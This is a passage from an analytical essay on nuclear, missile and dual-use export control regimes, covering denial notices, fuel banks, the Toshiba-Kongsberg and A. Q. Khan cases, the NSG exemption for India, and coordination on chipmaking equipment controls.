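| Black-box supply | Copying of the supplied equipment | The recipient seizes the plant and misuses it |

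The MTCR's presumption of denial applies whatever the buyer says the item is for. In the rare cases where a government approves a Category I sale, it must obtain a binding promise from the recipient's government not to modify, copy or pass on the item without consent. It must also take responsibility for ensuring that the recipient uses the item only as stated. The ban on selling production facilities has no exceptions, because a buyer with a factory can become a supplier.

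A rule this broad also blocks sales that few members fear. It covers satellite launch rockets because they can work as ballistic missiles with a different payload and guidance. CSIS reports that a restrictive reading of the rule once prevented foreign sales of Arrow 3, an Israeli missile interceptor that Germany is now buying. The United States had exported Category I drones only to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, according to the Congressional Research Service's September 2025 account. The presumption clearly restrained American sales, but other suppliers were still free to sell instead.

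Governments normally review Category II exports case by case, so they can approve a sale to one buyer and refuse it to another. The MTCR asks them to consider six factors, including the recipient's missile and space programmes, how much the item would help them, and the risk that terrorists might obtain it. This approach avoids blocking ordinary trade in dual-use parts, but it depends heavily on good intelligence and on members wanting the same outcome. The 1993 transfer that led to American sanctions on China consisted of Category II items for the M-11. Even with case-by-case review, a buyer can, through separately approved purchases, acquire the components of a missile that the government would have refused to sell.

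Nuclear suppliers rely more on inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) credits the Zangger Committee with the original conditions of supply, which required safeguards only on the item sold. In 1992 the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition for new nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, with exceptions for existing contracts and for safety.

The new condition gave states outside the NPT a reason to accept inspection everywhere, because otherwise they would lose access to most of the world's reactor market. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while under full-scope safeguards. It had agreed to declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors mostly checked what it declared. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. North Korea's announcement in 2003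 that it was withdrawing from the NPT exposed another weakness, which is that safeguards can warn that a state is preparing to misuse a plant but can't make the state return it.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the hardest case, since they can make material for reactors or for bombs. In 2004 the United States proposed selling them only to states that already had full-scale working plants. Some NSG members wanted to keep the option of buying them, and in June 2011 the group agreed on criteria instead. A recipient must belong to the NPT and comply with it fully, have no breach of its safeguards obligations pending before the IAEA's board, follow the NSG's export guidelines, and meet standards for safety and physical protection. It must also have the Additional Protocol in force or, in the meantime, an approved regional inspection arrangement. That alternative accommodated Argentina and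 Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants but had not accepted the protocol.

These criteria are much more precise than "restraint", so a buyer can see in advance what it has to do. They still leave governments free to refuse a buyer that meets all of them. They are weakest against a state whose intentions change after the sale, and they don't affect states that build centrifuges themselves, which Kemp found most successful developers had done.

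The 2011 guidelines also call for black-box supply, though less directly, by asking suppliers to seek terms that let the recipient operate an enrichment plant without being able to reproduce it. The supplier makes and installs the centrifuges, and the operator feeds uranium in and takes the product out without learning how the machines work inside. The Enrichment Technology Company, owned by Urenco (a British, Dutch and German enrichment firm) and its French competitor, has equipped plants in France and New Mexico this way.

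Neither country was a likely proliferator, so the arrangement has barely been tested against a determined recipient. Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China from the 1990s, and China now builds its own machines. But China had been studying centrifuges since the 1950s, and it's unclear how much it learned from the Russian ones. A black box also doesn't stop the buyer from expelling the supplier, which was Kissinger's objection to jointly run plants. The buyer could then try to make weapons-grade uranium with the machines it had, although it would struggle to replace them as they broke.

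Black-box supply makes copying harder and full-scope safeguards make misuse easier to detect, so they work better together. Neither is as reliable as not selling the plant. They make most sense when the recipient could get a plant elsewhere or build its own within a few years.

### The recipients' objection

Many states that buy nuclear technology see these conditions as the work of a cartel. The suppliers write the rules in private, and several of them already own the kinds of plant they refuse to sell. Recipients also argue that the rules breach Article IV of the NPT, which recognises the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

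The objection is strongest where suppliers have added conditions over time. States that joined the NPT in 1970 accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities in return for a promise of cooperation. They didn't agree to the Additional Protocol or to a special test for enrichment plants. From their point of view, they had already met the agreed conditions for cooperation when the suppliers added new ones.

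The suppliers reply that Article IV makes the right subject to the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, and that a promise to facilitate exchange doesn't oblige any particular government to sell any particular plant. They add that trade would shrink without these conditions, because few governments would export reactors that might help to build a bomb. Their reading of the treaty is reasonable, and the 1992 condition imposed nothing new on NPT members, which had already accepted full-scope safeguards. Their argument is less convincing on enrichment, where existing owners keep a commercial advantage and buyers remain dependent on them. Fuel guarantees are meant to deal with that dependence.

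### Fuel assurances

Buyers had good reason to worry about depending on suppliers. In *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Neff and Jacoby (1979) describe how Australia withdrew from the uranium market from 1972 to 1976, and how in 1977 Canada withheld uranium it had contracted to sell to Japan and others. They warn that new non-proliferation conditions could make supply look even less reliable, and so encourage countries to build the enrichment and reprocessing plants the conditions were meant to discourage.

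Neff and Jacoby distinguished a sudden interruption in supply from a longer-term inability to sign contracts on acceptable terms. They thought that after an interruption, most countries with large nuclear programmes could keep their reactors running for three to six years without new uranium, because fuel takes so long to make and utilities held large stocks. Their report was mainly about the longer-term problem. They expected fuel supply to become more secure if suppliers agreed on uniform conditions, and feared that both supply and non-proliferation would suffer if they didn't. This gives some support to the suppliers' claim that common rules can help buyers too.

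The IAEA's fuel bank addresses the first problem. The Nuclear Threat Initiative pledged $50 million for it in 2006, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, provided that governments contributed another $100 million. Some developing countries suspected that the bank was a scheme to make them give up enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved it in December 2010, 28 members voted in favor, none voted against, and six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The approved rules don't require a state to give up any nuclear technology.

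The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full load of fuel for a large reactor. A state can buy some at the market price if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it can't get fuel commercially or from another government. It must also have full-scope safeguards and no unresolved safeguards breach before the board.

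No country is known to have drawn on the bank, on the 120-tonne reserve that Russia keeps at Angarsk, or on an American reserve of about 230 tonnes. Emergency stocks are meant for rare events and may reassure buyers even if they are never used, so the lack of withdrawals doesn't prove that they have failed. The ordinary market has also worked well enough that few countries have needed help. The United Arab Emirates, for example, agreed in 2009 to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and buys its fuel from several foreign suppliers.

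The bank also has a technical limit. It stores uranium hexafluoride, which a manufacturer still has to turn into fuel assemblies. Neff and Jacoby note that assemblies made for one reactor generally don't fit another, and they considered an interruption in fuel fabrication worse than one in uranium supply or enrichment. A state whose only fabricator had stopped deliveries could therefore have a right to the bank's uranium and still be unable to run its reactor.

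Fuel guarantees are most useful to governments that mainly want electricity. Iran helped finance the French-led Eurodif enrichment plant in the 1970s but never received fuel from it, and has cited that experience as a reason to enrich uranium itself. Russia later supplied fuel for Iran's reactor at Bushehr, but Iran kept enriching. It may have distrusted every foreign supplier or wanted the option of a weapon, and a fuel bank would have done little to change either.

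## Preventing undercutting and answering violations

A buyer that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another supplier with easier ones. CoCom's members could veto such a sale, while most of the later groups only expect a government to consult any member that has already refused the buyer.

### CoCom's veto

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy items and dual-use industrial goods. The industrial list caused most of the arguments, because Western firms sold many of these goods to civilian customers. A member could approve the less advanced items on its own and tell the others afterwards. More advanced items needed an exception, which members agreed at their weekly meeting in Paris.

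Members seldom had to reject a request formally, because a government whose request drew objections usually withdrew it or offered a less capable machine. The procedure also showed each member what its competitors wanted to sell before they sold it. This made open undercutting very difficult, but it gave rivals commercial information and a chance to delay each other's contracts.

In the late 1970s the United States requested more exceptions than any other CoCom member, although it also argued for the strictest controls. American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for many cases. Other governments also tended to interpret the list more narrowly, so fewer of their sales needed an exception. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States stopped supporting exceptions for the Soviet Union, a policy it kept until 1989. By the mid-1980s many requests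 concerned China, which members had begun to treat more leniently than the Soviet bloc.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended. Its members agreed in 1990 to replace the industrial list with a much shorter one, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that on 16 November 1993 the 17 members decided to close CoCom because its East–West focus no longer suited the risks they faced. It closed on 31 March 1994. The members went on applying its lists nationally, but they had no common procedure for individual sales for 31 months, until Wassenaar's lists and exchange of information started on 1 November 1996.

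Wassenaar took over CoCom's field, but its members cannot veto each other's exports as CoCom's could. European governments had accepted a veto on trade with a shared military adversary, but they had much less reason to let other members block their sales to the rest of the world. Russia was also joining the new arrangement, so a veto would have let CoCom's former target block Western exports. Wassenaar's rules make each export decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Russia and Ukraine go further and regard the dual-use list as only a reference list.

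### Notices instead of votes

The table compares the later groups' rules on denial notices. It draws on the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (2026) account of its own procedures, and Wassenaar's rules. The MTCR's row and the missing deadlines come from GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study by the US Congress's auditors.

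| Agreement | Deadline for reporting a refusal | How long the refusal counts | What a second supplier must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | None in 2002 | Until it expires or the refusing government rescinds it | Consult that government before approving the sale |
| NSG, dual-use items | None in 2002 | No published period | Consult before approving |
| MTCR | None in 2002 | No published period | Consult before approving |
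| Wassenaar, sensitive items | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 | Three years | Report its own approval to all members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60 |
| Wassenaar, other dual-use items | Twice a year, in aggregate | No period | Nothing |

None of the four requires the second supplier to refuse the sale after consultation, even if the first supplier objects. Consultation helps mainly when the second supplier didn't know why the first had refused, or would be embarrassed to go ahead after hearing the reason.

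The Australia Group's rule is also narrow. It applies to an "essentially identical" export, which means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. A buyer can try to get around it by setting up a new company. The rule doesn't cover refusals under national catch-all controls, so another member can sell an unlisted item without consulting anyone.

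Suppose on 1 March country A refuses to license the export of a precision machine tool to an aircraft-parts company because it suspects the company of supplying a centrifuge programme. Such tools appear on both the NSG's and Wassenaar's lists, and this one is on Wassenaar's sensitive list. The company then applies to country B.

Under the NSG's procedure, B can't approve the sale until it has spoken to A, if A has sent its notice. A can explain its suspicion and perhaps share some intelligence. B may still approve the machine, but it will know about the risk, and A will know that B is considering the sale.

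If only Wassenaar's rules apply, A has until 30 April to report its refusal, and B could approve the sale in the meantime without knowing about the refusal. Even if A's notice has arrived, B can approve the sale on 5 May without contacting A, and then has until 4 July to report the approval. By then the machine could be in the buyer's factory, and A would have no way to get it back, despite having good reason to complain.

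If the buyer was in a Communist country, CoCom would have asked A before B could license the machine. That is a stronger protection than either of the later procedures, but all three depend on someone submitting an honest application.

### What members leave out of their notices

The notice system depends on governments reporting their refusals, and in 2002 many weren't doing so. GAO counted 951 reported refusals across the four groups, 66 percent of them from three countries. In each group, between 45 and 65 percent of the members had never reported one. Some of these countries may have received few applications. Officials in Australia, France and Japan also discouraged firms from applying for licences they were likely to refuse, so there was no refusal to report and the other members got no warning.

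The United States was one of the most active reporters, but it failed to tell the Australia Group about 27 export licences it refused between 1996 and 2002. The exports were bound for countries including China, India and Syria, and 15 of them involved chemicals that could serve as precursors for toxic agents. The State Department replied that it had refused the licences for reasons unrelated to chemical or biological weapons, but the group's secretariat thought the United States should have reported the refusals anyway. The secretariat had the better argument, because a supplier considering a similar sale needs to know about the buyer, whatever the first government's reason for refusing.

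Wassenaar's members met their reporting deadlines only about 36 percent of the time, though its secretariat warned that the data were incomplete. The other groups couldn't measure delays. The Australia Group and the MTCR still delivered notices on paper, one weekly and the other monthly, while the NSG's electronic system took an average of two days. One group's chair told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another seller.

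The auditors also found that nobody could check whether members were following the no-undercut rules. The Australia Group, the MTCR and the NSG collected reports of refusals but not of approvals, so a member that approved a sale without consulting would leave no record with the group. Wassenaar collected reports of approvals for sensitive items, but only as six-monthly totals too general to reveal undercutting. In May 2002 the United States proposed that NSG members report approvals. Some worried that this would reveal commercial secrets, an objection AI companies would probably raise to a similar scheme. One State Department official saw no need to report approvals because members policed themselves and trusted each other.

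Electronic systems have probably made the notices faster since then, but consultation still depends on officials who know each other and answer calls. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments in March 2025. If that continues, the other members may find it harder to ask US officials why they refused a buyer.

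### How violations come to light

Denial notices concern sales that a government has stopped. When a forbidden sale goes ahead, members usually learn about it from intelligence, customs seizures, checks on the buyer or people inside the firms involved.

Intelligence agencies can expose a network that no single customs office could see. But they may keep watching to protect a source or learn more while the deliveries continue. Proving that a government knew what its firms were doing can also be hard, which GAO gives as one reason members struggle to enforce their commitments.

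Customs officers are most effective when someone tells them which container to search. In April 2003 the authorities removed 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes from a French ship in Egypt, after Germany learned that the tubes were probably bound for North Korea's centrifuge programme. The German exporter had shipped them even though officials had told it that it could not, so the refusal alone would not have stopped them.

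An end-use check is meant to establish whether the item is where the buyer promised to put it. In 1994 the United States licensed the sale of machine tools by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to China for a civil aircraft centre in Beijing. The following year the company found that some of them had gone to a factory in Nanchang that made military aircraft and missiles. The check detected the diversion, but only after China had the machines. A supplier would learn even less from inspecting software or technical drawings after delivery, because the buyer can copy them.

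Whistleblowers can reveal violations that paperwork was designed to hide. CoCom learned about its most notorious violation from a whistleblower, but few employees are in a position to expose violations, and fewer are willing.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In April 1981 the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four large milling machines to a Soviet trading organisation for about $17 million. The machines moved along nine axes and could shape ship propellers up to 11 metres across. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controllers that guided them. A smoothly finished propeller makes less noise, which makes a submarine much harder to detect.

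CoCom's rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting simpler machines, which could control only two axes at once and didn't need CoCom's approval. Kongsberg similarly misled Norwegian officials about the controllers. Two Japanese trading companies, C. Itoh and Wako Koeki, helped arrange the deal. The machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad from late 1982, and technicians from both manufacturers helped install them. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four more machines, each with five axes.

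The other members could not use their veto because nobody asked them for an exception. The United States opposed all exceptions for the Soviet Union at the time, so an honest application would have failed. A strict rule can give a dishonest exporter more reason to disguise a sale, especially if its government doesn't inspect the goods.

Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for Wako Koeki in Moscow, wrote to CoCom about the sale in December 1985. CoCom passed his allegation to the Japanese government. Toshiba Machine repeated its false account, and the trade ministry accepted it. The ministry both promoted and controlled Japanese exports, which may explain why it didn't press harder. American officials kept raising the matter with Tokyo and Oslo, and Norway opened its own investigation. Japanese police searched Toshiba Machine's offices in the spring of 1987, more than four years after the first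 deliveries.

In May 1987 Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year. Toshiba Corporation owned just over half of the firm, and its chairman and its president both resigned in July, although the company said it had known nothing about the sale. The three-year limit for prosecuting the original exports had passed, so prosecutors had to rely on later shipments of parts and software. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary.

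Congress wanted a harsher response. Several members smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group and from Kongsberg. American companies that bought Toshiba's components lobbied against the ban. The law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports only from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. It also barred the federal government from buying from their parent companies. Both bans lasted three years and had exceptions.

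The military damage remains disputed. Soviet submarines became much quieter in the 1980s, and American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage ran from about $1 billion to $30 billion. But the Victor III, a noticeably quieter Soviet submarine, entered service before the machines arrived. The American navy officer John Walker had been selling secrets to Moscow since the late 1960s, which helped the Soviet navy understand how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. Much of a submarine's noise also comes from its machinery, which a better propeller does not make quieter.

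Norwegian investigators reported in October 1987 that firms in several other CoCom countries had also supplied advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union, some with Kongsberg controllers. If so, Toshiba Machine may have improved a capability that Soviet shipyards already partly had. The sale probably helped them make good propellers faster and more consistently. The $30 billion figure depends on the sale having caused nearly all of the Soviet improvement, which the dates don't support.

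### The A. Q. Khan network

CoCom could identify which governments had failed to control Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, built a supply chain in which responsibility was much harder to assign. He had bought parts for Pakistan through European and Asian middlemen since the 1970s. From the late 1980s, he and some of the same middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

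Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and also received a Chinese design for a nuclear warhead. The whole purchase was worth roughly $100 million. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman working from Dubai, coordinated orders with suppliers in several countries. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made 14 types of component under a contract worth about $3.4 million, and the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner supervised the work there. Workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and a South African firm built the piping system that would feed uranium into the centrifuges.

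Most of these businesses needed to make only one part of the plant, and some could plausibly claim not to know what it was for. Scomi said it thought its components were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian law required no licence for them. In Dubai's free-trade zones, traders could change the paperwork and send the goods on to another destination. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the NSG, but people or firms also worked for the network in Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa while those countries were members.

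A no-undercut rule could do very little here, because it takes effect once a supplier refuses an application, and the network avoided making applications that would be refused. When a firm did turn down an order, the middlemen could split it into smaller orders or move it to another country.

American and British intelligence services had watched the network for several years before they acted openly. In October 2003 they traced a shipment of centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Its owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers bound for Libya. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. It had already been negotiating with London and Washington for months, so the seizure may have hurried the decision more than caused it.

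Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and said he had acted without his government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later withdrew the confession, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person, so it is still uncertain how much Pakistani officials knew. If senior officers approved the sales, stronger licensing laws in Pakistan would not have stopped them.

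### Catch-all controls and Resolution 1540

Control lists were poorly suited to stopping a network that bought ordinary materials and split its orders. Catch-all controls were better suited because they also cover unlisted items. Under the Australia Group's version, an exporter that knows an item is meant for chemical or biological weapons must tell its government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

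The Australia Group was the first of the four groups to require catch-all controls, in June 2002, before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Wassenaar agreed on a statement on unlisted dual-use items in December 2003. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all mechanism to its guidelines at its 2004 meeting in Göteborg.

Catch-all controls work well when a government has a tip and can warn the exporter in time, but they are much weaker when they depend on what the exporter knew. GAO found that some countries had to show that an exporter definitely knew about the weapons use, while the United States had to show only that it knew or suspected. A firm in Scomi's position would be hard to convict under the stricter test. The US Commerce Department itself found catch-all cases difficult to detect, investigate and prosecute.

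UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, covers countries outside the supplier groups. It requires every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control exports, transit, brokering and financing that could help them do so. President George W. Bush had called for such a resolution in September 2003, before the public learned about the Khan network. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted for the resolution.

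The resolution made export controls a legal duty for countries that had never accepted the suppliers' political commitments. But it requires "appropriate" and "effective" measures without defining either word or including a control list. The committee that oversees it can collect reports and arrange assistance, but it can't punish a country that does nothing. Some developing countries objected that fifteen states were writing law for everyone else. Even so, a state that lets people trade centrifuge parts on its territory can no longer claim that it has no obligation to stop them.

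### Who paid for the violations

The people who arranged these sales bore a fairly small share of the cost. Toshiba Machine's fine was about 0.1 percent of the price of the propeller machines. Toshiba Corporation's shareholders and staff paid much more through lost American business, although few of them could have known about the sale. The ban on federal contracts also applied to Kongsberg's parent company, a Norwegian state-owned company already in serious financial trouble.

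Most of the Khan network's members also escaped long prison terms. Tahir was detained without trial in Malaysia for four years. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer who had organised the work in South Africa, received a suspended sentence. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, another middleman, to five and a half years. Urs Tinner, his brother and their father were not convicted in Switzerland until 2012, when they had already spent most or all of their sentences in custody. They had secretly helped the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the documents in their case. Pakistan faced no serious penalty, since the United States needed its help in Afghanistan and named it a major non-NATO ally in June 2004.

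Governments changed their laws more than they punished offenders. In 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five, lengthened the maximum export ban from one year to three, and hired more licensing staff. Toshiba set up a strict internal system for checking sensitive exports. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Malaysia was slow to act, taking six years after a factory there had supplied a nuclear weapons programme. American pressure and Resolution 1540 probably both contributed to these laws.

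Tougher laws did not deter every firm. In 2001 the Japanese company Mitutoyo exported precision measuring machines to Scomi without a proper licence, after using software to make them appear less accurate than they were. The sale was uncovered only when foreign inspectors found one of the machines in Libya. In 2007 a Japanese court fined the company 45 million yen, more than twenty times Toshiba Machine's fine, and gave its former president a suspended sentence.

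Governments that break their own commitments have faced even less punishment than firms. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India's Tarapur reactors. The reactors were under safeguards, but India had not accepted the full-scope safeguards the NSG requires. Russia claimed an exception for safety. At a special meeting the month before, 32 of the 34 members present had said the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Several governments and the European Union protested, but the NSG could not stop the shipment, and Russia supplied Tarapur again in 2006.

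Between 1998 and 2002 the State Department sent at least 34 diplomatic protests to 11 other members of the four groups about proposed exports. It couldn't tell GAO whether the sales had gone ahead, so the US government couldn't know whether its protests worked. A supplier considering a forbidden sale would also have had little reason to fear a protest, and the chance that the sale would go undiscovered for a long time made it more tempting.

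## Acting when members disagree: exceptions, vetoes and smaller groups

Unlike Russia at Tarapur, the United States asked the NSG's other members to change the rule before it traded with India. Any one of them could have blocked the change, because the group had made decisions by consensus since France insisted on it in 1975.

### The exemption for India

India had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT. To meet the NSG's condition of full-scope safeguards, it would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors and in effect give up its arsenal. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed that India would instead separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and accept IAEA inspection of the civilian plants. In return, the United States would ask Congress and the NSG to allow nuclear trade with India. India later put 14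 of its 22 power reactors on the civilian list.

American officials argued that the deal would help India meet its growing energy needs and bring it closer to the non-proliferation system, since India would apply the NSG's guidelines to its own exports. Their best argument was that India would never accept full-scope safeguards, so insisting on them kept inspectors out of most of its reactors. Bush also wanted India as a partner while China's power grew, and American firms hoped for reactor orders.

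More than a dozen countries, including China and Japan, initially opposed the US-India nuclear deal, according to a news report reposted on a blog (srivastavaak, 2008, *45 Nation Group OKs Lndmark US-India Nuke Deal*). Many of them worried that India would conduct another nuclear test. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said in August 2008 that his country was exploring terms that would end trade if India tested again, according to the Arms Control Association. Howard Berman, a senior congressman, urged the US government to accept such a condition. Some members also wanted to bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

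American law already contained versions of both conditions, but the Bush administration rejected them for the group, a decision criticized in the Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business for the NSG*. The position was strange because the United States had spent decades trying to prevent undercutting, and if India tested again, American firms might have to stop selling while French and Russian firms carried on.

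India demanded a "clean" exemption. On 5 September 2008 its foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly promised to keep India's voluntary halt to testing and negotiate an Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Austria, which had held out longest along with Ireland and New Zealand, called India's promises "decisive". But the Arms Control Association points out that Mukherjee was repeating existing positions, and that the protocol would be largely symbolic while India kept its weapons plants running. China had opposed the exemption more quietly. Lewis (2008), an arms control analyst, wrote that China apparently changed its position only when Bush appealed directly to President Hu Jintao.

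The members adopted the American draft by consensus on 6 September, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). This let them sell trigger-list items to India's inspected civilian plants without requiring full-scope safeguards. The text based this policy on India's commitments, including its halt to nuclear testing and its support for a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported that members also had to tell each other at every plenary what they had transferred to India.

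The members reached consensus partly by leaving it unclear what would happen if India tested a nuclear weapon again. The text doesn't mention future tests directly, and it applies "without prejudice to national positions". Several governments explained after the vote how they understood the text. Japan said the exemption depended on India keeping its commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". India has not tested since 1998, so no supplier has had to decide which reading to follow.

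### Chashma and India's application to join

Before it joined the NSG in 2004, China had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. In 2010 it confirmed that it would build two more. Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards either, but China argued that the new reactors came under its earlier agreement and so counted as an existing contract. The United States replied that the two reactors went beyond what China had described when it joined. The group could not stop the sale, and both reactors were running by 2017, under IAEA inspection. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and started a fifth at Chashma.

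India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. China said the group should first agree on criteria for admitting states outside the NPT, and it has blocked India's entry ever since. India can already buy reactors and fuel, so it has lost little trade. But as a non-member, it has no say in the rules and can't veto Pakistan's application.

### Whether the exemption weakened the rule

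China would probably have built the Chashma reactors without the Indian exemption, although critics often cite them as evidence that the exemption encouraged other suppliers to ignore the rule. China had been supplying Chashma since the 1990s, and Russia had already broken the same rule at Tarapur. China also defended its sale as an existing contract and did not ask for an exemption of its own. The timing does support the critics, since China confirmed the sale less than two years after the exemption, when the United States was in a weak position to object. The exemption also made the sale less embarrassing for China.

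The group has exempted no other country in the 18 years since. In 2011 it took back part of what it had given India by adopting criteria for enrichment and reprocessing sales that require a buyer to belong to the NPT, which rules India out. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that Indian newspapers and opposition parties immediately attacked the criteria as a reversal of the exemption.

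The exemption may have done more harm by helping India make weapons. The Arms Control Association argued that foreign fuel would let India use more of its own uranium for bombs without losing electricity. Inspecting the civilian reactors can't prevent this, because the domestic uranium that foreign fuel replaces never enters them. India was short of uranium in 2008, so the argument is strong, but outsiders don't know how much extra weapons material India has made as a result.

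The members would probably have done better to set conditions that any country could meet, instead of exempting India by name. India got access to the market largely by repeating promises, and after that the group had little left to offer it. Pakistan had no way to qualify for the same treatment. When India applied for membership, China could reasonably ask for the general criteria that the group had failed to write in 2008.

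### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

Under the consensus rule, a determined majority wore down a few objectors in the Indian case, but Russia has held out at the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that Russia has vetoed new entries on the control lists of Wassenaar, the MTCR and the NSG. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar's members have discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but governments have had to adopt them outside the arrangement.

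The other members can't easily remove Russia. According to an analysis reported by WorldECR (2024), Russia would not vote for its own expulsion or leave, because membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that could harm its interests. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that Russia has also kept out new members, including Montenegro.

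Members still agree on minor changes. In one recent plenary statement, the Wassenaar Arrangement lists updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes and seabed surveying equipment. Members also removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. These changes maintain the existing list but do little to control the newest technologies.

The veto matters less than it might because Wassenaar's list is only a minimum, and members can control more items under their own laws. In 2024 several members, including Britain, France and Canada, added national controls on much the same items. They had already discussed the technical details at Wassenaar, which made it easier to write matching entries in their national control lists.

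The United States gave other countries a reason to adopt matching controls. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced new export controls together with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent ones, according to CFISS. For example, an American firm needs a licence to export a cooling system for quantum computers to most countries, but not to one that the department recognises as having an equivalent control on that item. The buyer's government can then stop the system from being re-exported to a more worrying destination.

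This rewards countries for joining, whereas governments in this field have more often relied on threats. The United States gives up little, only the right to review sales to countries it already trusts. The reward is weaker for a country that buys few American goods of this kind or earns more by selling its own without restrictions.

European Union members had an extra difficulty because their common list follows the regimes' lists. Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains that the European Commission had only limited scope to add items. While the common list remained unchanged, each member state had to act separately, and exporters faced different rules in different countries. The Commission added quantum technology, semiconductor manufacturing and testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits on 8 September 2025, according to WorldECR's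 *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

By June 2026 nobody had created a successor to Wassenaar. SIPRI says proposals for alternative arrangements had gained little support, and takes this as evidence that the existing regimes still have a unique role. That may be too generous, since governments can also keep an institution because it is hard to replace. But Wassenaar still gives officials a place to work out technical definitions, even when governments then have to enact them nationally.

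The matching controls also fall outside Wassenaar's deadlines for reporting refusals, which apply only to items on its own lists. A government that refuses to export a newly controlled quantum computer therefore has no Wassenaar duty to tell the others, though governments can still exchange this information privately.

### Why three countries mattered in chipmaking equipment

A few governments can restrain a technology on their own if their firms make almost all of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares nuclear and AI supply chains. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies.

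One such step is lithography, which uses light to print microscopic circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines are the next best option, and ASML dominates that market too, with Japan's Nikon a distant second. American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, along with Japan's Tokyo Electron, make much of the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip.

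The United States, the Netherlands and Japan therefore each supplied equipment that a Chinese chipmaker would struggle to replace. Each could also undermine the others' restrictions by continuing to sell. If only American firms stopped selling, Chinese factories could buy some of the same tools from Tokyo Electron and still get lithography machines from ASML.

### The bargaining from 2019 to 2024

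The first dispute was about a single EUV machine that ASML planned to send to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale under its own law. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in the opinion newsletter amuse, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and American officials shared an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

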